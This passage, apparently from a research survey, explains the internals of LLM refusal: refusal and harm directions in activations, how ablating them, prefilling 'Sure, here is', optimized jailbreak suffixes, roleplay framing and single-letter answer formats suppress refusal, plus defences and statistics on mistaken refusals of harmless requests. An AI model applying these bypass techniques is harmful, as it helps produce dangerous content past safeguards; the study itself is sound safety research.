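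Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to reconsider a harmful answer, but they don't always do so. Bach and colleagues prefilled Qwen 3 8B's answers to 384 harmful requests. In 145 cases the model discussed whether the answer was safe, but 136 of those answers were harmful anyway. The discussion usually came after harmful content had appeared.

Training a model to reason about safety can change much more than the opening of its responses. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compared a model before and after this training. The KL divergence between the two versions stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety data, but remained very low on general data, so it's unlikely that the training just changed the model's style everywhere. But the model might have learned a distinctive way of writing about harmful requests, so high KL doesn't show that it could stop a harmful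 answer partway through.

An average over many answers can also hide failures. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six chat models to reason about safety using other models' reasoning. In the example they show, a trained model's unsafe answers had a lower average KL from the original model than its safe ones, meaning that it wrote more like the original model when it failed.

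However, the two groups of answers overlapped. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that only some tokens determine whether an answer is safe, so averaging over all tokens adds noise. When they sampled eight answers to each request and kept the one with the highest KL, the attack success rate fell by 17% to 32%, depending on the benchmark. They also found that for many requests, most of the eight answers were safe but one was unsafe. The same model can therefore apply its safety training to a request on one attempt and not on the next.

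In reasoning models, the important tokens may come before the visible answer. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier on models' internal vectors to estimate how strongly they were inclined to refuse. In reasoning models that did badly on safety tests, the estimate stayed high during the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-trained models showed little or no drop. A KL curve that began at the first word of the answer would not show this drop.

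A short span of important tokens can also be useful for defence. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two chat models assess the user's intent and write a decision to comply or refuse before each reply. Even before further training, forcing the decision to refuse always produced a safe reply, much as starting the reply with a refusal did for the base models. Training then changed the models mainly on the tokens of the assessment and decision. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe replies across five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 60% to 90%, but refusals of harmless requests also doubled on one test, from 10% to 20%.

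A safety-trained model isn't weak against every attack just because its KL divergence from the base model is concentrated in a few early tokens. In the multi-turn attacks, the model still wrote the decision whether to refuse, so the attacker could influence it only through the conversation. An attacker who can prefill the answer could also write the decision.

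## Finding and editing refusal in a model's activations

Comparing a chat model's probabilities with its base model's shows where safety training affected an answer, but not which internal signals produce a refusal. To find those signals, researchers change the vectors in the residual stream while a model runs and check whether it still refuses. In many chat models, changing the vectors along a single direction is enough to turn refusal off or on. Later studies found more directions with this effect, and a separate direction that tracks whether the request is harmful.

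### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens, where the model has read the request but hasn't started its answer. For one layer and one token position, let μ be the average vector for the harmful requests and ν the average for the harmless ones. The difference in means is

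r = μ − ν

Much of what is peculiar to individual requests averages out, so r mostly reflects what distinguishes the two groups.

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points the same way but has length 1. The dot product r̂ · x, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far a vector x extends along this direction. Removing that component gives

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

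and adding the direction gives

x′ = x + r

Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of thousands, with a harmless average of (1, 1) and a harmful average of (4, 5). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the vector (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along r̂. Removing it leaves

(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

which has no component along r̂. A harmless request with the vector (2, 1) has a component of 2. Adding r turns its vector into (5, 5), the same as the harmful request's.

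Adding the refusal direction shifts every vector by the same amount, while removing it sets each vector's component along that direction to zero, so the two operations are not opposites. Removal zeroes the component even for harmless requests, which average 1.4 in this example. Arditi and colleagues added the direction at only one layer but removed it at every layer, which stops later layers from writing it back.

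Each combination of layer and template token gives a different candidate for r. Gemma 7B has 28 layers and five template tokens after the request, so there are 140 candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal on 32 held-out harmful requests. On 32 held-out harmless requests, adding the candidate also had to cause refusal, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block a word such as "I" rather than affect whatever leads the model to refuse.

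### What the edits did

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Unedited, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests and usually answered the 100 harmless ones. Removing the refusal direction made the models refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because the models largely stopped refusing without it, and sufficient because adding it made them refuse requests they would normally answer. Both terms describe the effect of an edit on an otherwise intact model. They don't rule out other directions with the same effect, or imply that this one could cause a refusal without the later layers that respond to it.

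On the held-out requests, removing the direction cut the chance that a response opened with a typical refusal to about 1.4% or less in every model (converted from average log-odds). Adding the direction raised that chance to about 99.9% in Gemma 7B but only about 53% in Llama 3 70B.

The effect of removing the direction also depended on the system prompt, a model's standing instructions. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests without its default system prompt but only 4.4% with it. Qwen 72B gave them to 79.2% without its prompt and 78.0% with it. Llama 2's prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that its wording wasn't the whole explanation. When the prompt was present, something other than this direction must have kept Llama 2 from giving harmful answers, though these figures don't show whether it refused or failed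 in some other way.

General damage to the models is unlikely to explain the lost refusals. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which covers topics such as misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the refusal direction represents. The name describes what the direction does, but it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. Their method can't settle this because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so the difference in means mixes signals of harm and refusal.

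When the refusal direction was added to its activations, Gemma 7B refused to list yoga's benefits and generated a warning that yoga can be dangerous. The model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or it may have begun a refusal and then added the kind of reason that usually follows one.

### Several directions and cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for vectors that caused refusal when added, stopped it when removed, and left answers to harmless requests unchanged. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, removing these vectors stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference in means, and did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

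They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. A concept cone consists of all the combinations

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Negative values of λ are excluded because they could weaken refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 random vectors from each cone and found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled vectors worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

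A single mechanism could produce a five-dimensional cone of vectors that cause refusal. Suppose that refusal depends only on the activations' component along one direction d. Adding a vector b raises that component by the length of b times the cosine between b and d, so any vector with a positive cosine will cause refusal if it is long enough. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with d, so all five can cause refusal through the same component.

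Removing a vector tests the single-direction explanation more strictly than adding one. If the activation lies along d, removing b leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the activation's component along d, or about four fifths when c is 0.45. One underlying direction can therefore easily explain why adding any vector in a cone causes refusal, but it less easily explains why removing any one of them stops refusal.

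Perpendicular directions can also depend on each other. Removing one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that layer but may change what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

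Several directions nearly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional independent direction raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more raised it above the rate for the difference in means. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such improvement. This is better evidence of separate routes to refusal than the cones are, because the effects of removing independent directions add up.

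The routes may still overlap, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same example answers, produced using the difference in means, and enforced independence only at the last token of the prompt. But an optimized suffix can weaken one of the independent directions from within the prompt, so these directions aren't just an artefact of editing.

The directions also differ in importance. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, a 2026 study, ranked them and found that removing directions suppressed refusal much less when the first was left in place. Adding the first direction made Qwen 3 8B refuse harmless requests. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and adding the fifth caused none. The study leaves open whether an implementation error caused this asymmetry. If the asymmetry is real, some directions help sustain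 refusal but can't cause it.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as incomplete questions or tasks they can't perform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Repeated estimates for the same kind averaged above 0.95, so the differences between kinds weren't just sampling noise.

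Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when added. The test used 200 requests, chosen so that each unedited model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In 30 of 33 combinations of model and direction, adding the direction raised both refusal rates to at least 90%. Differences between directions are hard to see when rates are this close to 100%, but weaker edits showed broadly the same pattern. One clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen 7B.

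The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. On Gemma, adding the direction from questions that treat the model as human made every refusal cite the model's limitations, while most directions from harmful requests produced refusals about safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent on the other models. On Llama 3 8B, for example, the same "human" direction most often produced safety refusals.

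Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of originally refused requests that each model stopped refusing, for five of the 11 directions and for one computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
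| Unsupported requests | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Joad and colleagues also state that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse. This result is hard to reconcile with the first row unless the two tests used different requests or settings. But the mixed direction clearly worked best, and the original 2024 direction also came from a mixture of harmful requests.

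A simple model can explain why adding the directions gives similar results and removing them doesn't. Suppose the direction for each kind of refusal is the sum of a shared core and an equally long part of its own, all perpendicular to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine of 0.5, close to what Joad and colleagues measured. Each direction has a cosine of about 0.71 with the core, so adding any of them strengthens the core, and a slightly larger edit makes up the difference. But removing one direction leaves about half of the core's squared length, because 1 − 0.71² is about 0.5. Averaging all 11 directions mostly cancels out the individual parts, which raises the cosine with the core to √(11/12), or about 0.96. Removing this average leaves only a twelfth of the core's squared length.

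Joad and colleagues found signs of such a core using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal. Many others were active in only one or a few kinds and matched particular styles or subjects, such as saying "I don't understand" or giving a legal disclaimer.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced what happens inside a model after an edit. They compared the difference in means with two vectors they had trained to control refusal. To find which connections between model components carried each vector's effect, they used an approximate form of activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to test what those values cause.

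Different vectors can cause refusal through largely the same later computation. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but the sets of connections they acted through overlapped by about 90%. The connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the effect of the difference-in-means vector, while random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%.

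### Judging a request harmful and declining it

The difference in means mixes harm with refusal because the two usually occur together. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated them in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by studying harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token. At the end of the request, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, they found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was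 only about 0.1.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show what the directions represent. Zhao and colleagues therefore had models say whether a request could cause harm, answering "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as asking how to make a cake, models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

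The result for the harmfulness direction is more informative, because a vector that only encouraged refusal should have made "No" more likely. The unchanged answer after adding the refusal direction is weaker evidence that the model's judgement stayed the same, since "No" is itself a refusal-like word. In one example, with a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction produced "No" even though the correct answer was "Certainly". In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said that after such edits the model may ignore the question and decline to answer, or it may still give an answer similar to "No".

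The evidence that the harmfulness direction changes a model's judgement is mixed too. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), adding such a direction reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's answers. It initially reversed 23% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, but the effect disappeared in a stricter test that controlled the size of the edit and compared the direction with random ones.

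Measurements at the last token of a request can also depend on which token it is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the identity of this token explained the readings along a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Models from the same training recipe still gave similar readings after a correction for this, so the direction probably carries other information too. But researchers who don't control for the last token could mistake a difference in wording for a difference in harmfulness.

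A low cosine between the harm and refusal directions can also come from the choice of prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* initially reported a cosine of about 0.1 and concluded that refusal used a feature separate from harm, but a controlled test on Qwen 2.5 1.5B contradicted this. The model refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words, and removing those words left the internal harm score unchanged. It also refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded alarming, although their average harm score was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. These mistaken refusals had lowered the measured cosine. They also show that a model can refuse requests it represents as fairly harmless, so refusal can depend mainly on harm without being the same signal.

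The separation between the harm and refusal directions appears in several kinds of model. *HARC* (2026), which trains models to couple the two directions, found a similar structure in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions diverged most in the late layers. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the clearest harm signal in a multilingual model at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal grew until the late layers. The two were nearly perpendicular at every layer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied longer conversations and more cautiously calls the directions "partially distinct".

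### Do these results conflict?

Later work, especially the result for Joad and colleagues' mixed direction, supports the "single direction" claim if it means that one direction is usually enough to control refusal. The cones and independent directions rule out the stronger reading, that only one direction can control it. Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and didn't claim to have found the best direction.

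Most of the remaining findings fit a mechanism in which signals of harm, missing information or the model's own limitations feed into a common signal that makes refusal more likely. Zhao and colleagues measured one of those inputs, Joad and colleagues compared several kinds of refusal, and Cheng and colleagues traced the shared path that follows.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that refusal directions are fairly consistent across risk categories, whereas Joad and colleagues stress how much they vary. This apparent disagreement may be due to which requests the researchers compared. Joad and colleagues included refusals unrelated to safety, and they found that the directions for safety-related refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest.

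The independent directions are harder to explain with a single shared signal. If all refusals passed through one, removing a direction that left that signal unchanged shouldn't reduce refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found that it did, which suggests that Gemma 2 2B has at least partly separate routes to refusal. A direct test would be to remove the shared signal first, then check whether the independent directions still affected the remaining refusals.

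Refusal seems to draw on moral content much more in Llama 3.1 8B than in OLMo 3 7B. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests that called for opposite moral judgements and patched activations between them. In OLMo, patching only 16 directions associated with moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but 24% of the effect on refusal. A comparable test on Llama gave 79% for moral judgement and 85% for refusal. With only 42 pairs, the gap within OLMo could be due to chance.

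### Why a simple edit doesn't imply a simple computation

Suppose a model uses a complicated calculation f to decide how strongly to refuse, then writes the result along r̂. Its activation is

x = u + f(request) r̂

where u is the rest of the vector and is perpendicular to r̂. Removing the component along r̂ leaves u, whatever f is. The calculation could be a list of forbidden words or a careful assessment of the user's intentions, and the edit would work equally well. It shows that the result passes through r̂ but not how the model arrived at it.

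Measurements in OLMo 3 suggest that many components write the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson measured the contributions of attention heads, the parallel units that move information between token positions. The most important head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLPs supplied 38% of everything written at that position.

Researchers also only partly know what those components respond to. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a representation of harm. But patching a single harm direction reproduced only 33% of the full effect on refusal, so most of what influenced refusal in this test is still unidentified.

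The refusal mechanism also seems to be redundant. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to select small sets of neurons and found that editing either set could make a model refuse, even though the sets overlapped by only 3% to 6%. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations varied along more directions during mistaken refusals of harmless requests than during refusals of harmful ones. A method that finds a single direction that works well for harmful requests may therefore miss much of what causes mistaken refusals.

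Refusal may also look low-dimensional partly because of where researchers measure it. Reblitz-Richardson found that in four models, activations at the template token just before the answer begins varied along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions. In the three models with comparable figures, activations at tokens inside the text varied along the equivalent of more than 33. This difference may arise partly because the template token is the same in every prompt. Any signal measured at that token, including one for moral judgement, will look low-dimensional.

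### Low-dimensional and shallow are different properties

Reblitz-Richardson calls safety training "shallow" because a simple edit can remove its effect. Qi and colleagues use the word for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The number of directions in the activations that control refusal (its dimensionality) does not determine how far into an answer the model can still refuse (its depth in tokens), or vice versa.

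Two hypothetical models show that a model can resist prefilling but not the removal of a direction, or the reverse. The first checks for harm at every token, writes the result along one direction, and stops answering whenever that value is high. It would resist prefilling because it could stop in the middle of an answer, but removing that direction would disable its refusals completely. The second refuses through 50 independent directions, but only at the last template token. Removing one direction would hardly affect it, but a prefilled opening would bypass all 50.

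The 2024 removal experiments can't show which of these a real model resembles more. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token position, including those in the answer, so the result doesn't show at which positions refusal depended on it. Removing it only after the first few answer tokens would be more informative. If a model that normally stops partway through a harmful answer then kept going, the late refusal must have depended on the same direction.

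Reblitz-Richardson experimented with prefilling the analysis of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. The model refused all seven harmless requests when the prefilled text objected to them, and complied with six of ten harmful requests when the text justified them. At least in these few cases, the decision whether to refuse was still open after the prompt had ended, but this doesn't show how many directions controlled it.

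*First Token Matters* (2026) followed the refusal direction from token to token in several reasoning models. It linked unsafe behaviour on harmful requests to a fall in the refusal signal as the reasoning began. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the signal also fell on harmless requests, so the fall alone doesn't show that a model is abandoning a refusal.

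## What happens inside a model during a jailbreak

A search that targets an affirmative opening scores a prompt suffix only on how likely it makes the first few words of the answer. But many of the suffixes it finds also weaken the refusal signal before the answer starts, so they can make the rest of a harmful answer more likely too. Prefilling supplies the opening words without changing the prompt, so comparing it with these suffixes shows how much the opening words alone contribute to a harmful answer.

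### One suffix and the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested a single optimized suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's activation at the last token of the prompt and the refusal direction.

The similarity was high for the requests alone and stayed high with the random strings, but it fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimized suffix. Something about that suffix, other than its length, lowered the refusal signal.

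The eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, their attention shifted to the suffix, and they wrote much less along the refusal direction. A head's attention weights at each position add up to 1, so more attention to the suffix leaves less for the rest of the prompt. These heads therefore pass on less information about the harmful request.

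Arditi and colleagues analyzed only one suffix on one model. They didn't move the attention back to see whether refusal returned, so the shift in attention could accompany the jailbreak without causing it.

### The template tokens as a bottleneck

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran a much larger study with causal tests. They produced 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B with ordinary GCG searches that targeted affirmative prefixes. Combining the suffixes with 741 harmful requests gave nearly 900,000 prompts. Although each search had used only one request, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

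To find out how the suffixes work, researchers used attention knockout, which stops tokens at one position from attending to tokens at another. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked the path from the suffix to different parts of the later text. Almost every attack failed when they blocked the path to the template tokens, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked the path to, for example, the affirmative opening. With the template tokens cut off, the answer tokens could still attend to the suffix directly, but that was rarely enough for a jailbreak.

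The template tokens seem to affect more than the first word of the answer. Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the answer to start with "Sure", and knocking out the suffix's influence on those tokens still made nearly every attack fail. When they supplied a whole affirmative prefix, the knockout still made more than 60% of attacks fail for most suffixes.

Many suffixes also made prefilling succeed more often than a meaningless string did. Prefilling fixes the opening of the response, so these suffixes must have raised h, the chance of harm after that opening, even though the search that found them never measured h.

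This can happen because the template tokens influence both the first word of the answer and, through attention, the words after it. A suffix that weakens the refusal signal at those tokens makes "Sure" more likely and also changes the information available to the rest of the answer. The search selects the suffix for the first effect, and the second comes with it. But the search would also keep a suffix that made the target phrase likely without weakening the refusal signal, and some of the failed attacks produced an agreement followed by a refusal.

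In a second test, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching on 300 pairs of attacks with the same request, where one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. They copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, although their prompts hadn't changed. Extending the patch into the answer helped slightly, and most of that improvement came from the answer's first few tokens.

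The patch replaces everything that attention brings to the template tokens, including information from the request. It therefore shows that these tokens can carry most of a jailbreak's effect, but not that the suffix's contribution alone would be enough to produce that effect. The knockout is better evidence about the suffix because it blocks only what the suffix contributes.

### How strongly a suffix dominates

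The attention output at the last template token, Y, is the sum of contributions from all the tokens it can read. If Y_T is the contribution from one part of the prompt, such as the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues define that part's dominance as

D(T) = (Y_T · Y) ÷ (Y · Y)

The scores for all parts add up to 1. Suppose the vectors had two entries, with the suffix contributing (4, 0) and the request (0, 2). The total would be (4, 2), so the suffix's dominance would be 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 and the request's would be 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2.

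In the upper half of the model's layers, the GCG suffixes' dominance was more than 1.5 times that of five other kinds of added text, including formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak that requires an affirmative start. In one example, the request's contribution began to fade after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. The pattern persisted among attacks that the model refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of compliance. But the correlation is moderate, and equally dominant suffixes can differ a lot in how often they work. Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, but not whether it pushes the model towards compliance, a joke or nonsense.

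Dominance might also explain why so many attacks on Gemma 2 9B produced off-topic answers. A suffix that crowds out the request at the template tokens could remove information about what the user wanted along with the signal that the request is harmful. This is speculative, since Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Comparing the request's dominance in attacks that produce on-topic and off-topic answers could test it.

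Ben-Tov and colleagues also used their findings to build a defence. It ranks the connections from the user's message to the template tokens by attention and cuts the strength of the top 1% to a tenth. It requires no training and works without identifying which part of the message is a suffix. On test sets where about 60% of attacks had worked, the defence reduced the success rate to 9% for Gemma 2 2B, 16% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points.

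The defence is further evidence that these connections matter, and it extends the finding to two more model families. It is weaker evidence about security, because the searches that produced the suffixes didn't account for the defence. A search against the defended model might find suffixes that act through more connections.

Researchers can also make the refusal signal the optimization target. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) found that targeting the signal across the whole network worked better than targeting it at one site, though larger models resisted the attack at the amount of computation used in the study.

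### What prefilling leaves unchanged

Prefilling can't affect the template tokens, because they come before the answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the independent researcher Alex Kwon used this to study how a prefilled opening affects the answer when the prompt's internal signals stay the same. Prefilling "Sure, here is" on Qwen 2.5 1.5B reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. In a separate sample of 50 answers produced under the attack, 48 weren't refusals, and 45 of those contained harmful content.

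Kwon trained a simple classifier to estimate, from the activation at the last prompt token, whether a request was harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that the model went on to answer scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones. This shows that the model answered these requests despite having a strong harm signal. It doesn't show that the signal withstands prefilling, because prefilling couldn't have changed these scores.

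With an opening less committal than "Sure, here is," the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the rest. The harm score was somewhat better than chance at predicting which ones it refused (0.63 to 0.72, where guessing gives 0.50). A stronger harm signal therefore seems to make refusal more likely, but "Sure, here is" usually outweighs it.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the model's activations while it answered. The edits covered the prefilled opening and the next 18 tokens.

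| Where the harm direction was added | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole window | 41 |
| First half | 42 |
| Second half, at double strength | 6 |
| First position only | 9 |

The "first half" covers only the prefilled words and about seven tokens after them, so the experiment can't show whether the same edit would work hundreds of tokens into an answer. The edit also had to include the prefilled words, because adding the direction only to the tokens the model generated restored at most 3% of refusals.

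Some of the restored refusals came from disturbing the model rather than from the harm signal. In a closely related test, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same size restored 14% on average. Individual random directions restored anywhere from 0% to 60%, so testing only one would have been a poor control.

In a more effective edit, Kwon averaged the model's early activations separately for refusals and for compliance after a prefill, then added the difference between the two averages. This restored refusal on 74% of new harmful requests, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The difference between refusing and complying at the start of an answer therefore includes more than the harm direction.

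### Why a prefilled answer continues

The prefill might work by switching off a safety mechanism, or the model might just be continuing the existing text. Kwon tested this by stopping the first few generated tokens from attending to the prefilled words. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers with harmful content.

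| Model | No change | Attention to the prefill removed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 51 | 18 | 50 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, base | 64 | 25 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 68 | 30 | 66 |

Harmful content fell by a similar amount in the base models, which have no safety training to disable. The prefill's effect on the answer must therefore come largely from ordinary text continuation, the tendency Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency.

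Safety training mattered more once the prefill's influence had weakened. In the small chat model, removing attention to the prefill raised refusals from 3% to 24%. Kwon also found that when compliant words became less likely, the chat model moved about eight times as much of the lost probability to refusal words as the base model did. The chat model still had a tendency to refuse, but the prefill usually kept it from doing so.

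These findings come from one author and mostly from models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Prefilling also reduced refusals in a 14-billion-parameter model, from 100% to 15%. But it was less effective in the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which still refused 24% of requests, and cutting attention to the prefill didn't clearly restore refusals there. Even in the small chat model, cutting attention didn't restore most of the lost refusals, so direct attention to the prefill explains only part of the effect.

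Prefilling and optimized suffixes can produce the same first words in different ways. A prefill gives the model harmful text to continue but leaves intact the signals from the prompt that lead to refusal. A suffix can weaken those signals before the response begins, which would explain why adding one makes prefilling more effective.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

Most hand-written jailbreaks don't specify an opening, but they may work through some of the same signals. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) tested 26 types of jailbreak on seven chat models in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in activations at the end of the user's message when they added the jailbreak to a harmful request.

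If different jailbreaks cause similar changes, subtracting one type's vector should block the others. The first column of numbers below gives the percentage of previously successful attacks that still worked after this subtraction. The second gives the percentage when Ball and colleagues first removed the part of each vector that lay along their harm direction. The last column shows the results for random vectors of the same size.

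| Chat model | Jailbreak vector | Without the harm component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 58.3 | 80.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

On the first three models, the vectors lost much of their effect without the harm component, though they still worked better than random vectors. Lowering the harm signal therefore seems to be a large part of what these jailbreaks have in common. On MPT 7B, however, removing the harm component made almost no difference.

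How much a jailbreak lowered the model's harm signal didn't predict how often it worked. Asking for a poem tended to lower the signal more than most other methods but succeeded on only 30% of requests to Qwen. A prompt called "evil confidant" lowered Qwen's signal less but succeeded on 96%. A model can evidently comply while its harm signal is still fairly high, perhaps because the prompt weakens refusal directly or gives the model a stronger reason to follow instructions.

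Roleplay prompts appear to weaken the link between harm and refusal. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) placed harmful requests inside four roleplay scenarios and wrote a harmless counterpart for each request. Average refusal rates, which had ranged from 41% to 99% across four models and two sets of requests, fell to about 10% or less.

They measured how well the model's activations still separated each harmful request from its counterpart. Let r be the average difference between the two without roleplay and δ the difference with it. The share that remains is

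(δ · r) ÷ (r · r)

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong as before in the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. When roleplay overcame a refusal, the late layers kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the difference at the request tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens. When the model still refused, they kept 0.26 to 0.30 at the template tokens. These figures come from three models. In two of them, the roleplay prompts also dropped a standard system message, but the third, Gemma 2 9B, had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

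Chowdhury and colleagues then edited the template tokens. Adding back the missing difference restored refusal in up to 100% of cases, although they chose and tested these edits on the same requests. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, using requests they had set aside, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those from a prompt without the fictional scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points.

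Activations at the template tokens therefore help cause the outcome, but they don't represent harmfulness alone. Edits that reversed the scenario's average effect also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 34 points on Llama and 87 points on Gemma.

### When the answer must be a single letter

An ordinary formatting instruction can have a similar effect. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model almost never refused the questions in multiple-choice form, even those it usually refused when asked without the answer options. In that form, it also answered the usually refused questions correctly about as often as the rest.

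The main cause was the instruction to reply with only a letter, not the options themselves. For questions the model usually refused, the probability of a typical refusal opener was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options without this instruction, and about 0.05 with it. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.035 to 0.038 in the multiple-choice version, about a third of the 0.11 to 0.12 in the open version and close to the value of about 0.03 for harmless questions.

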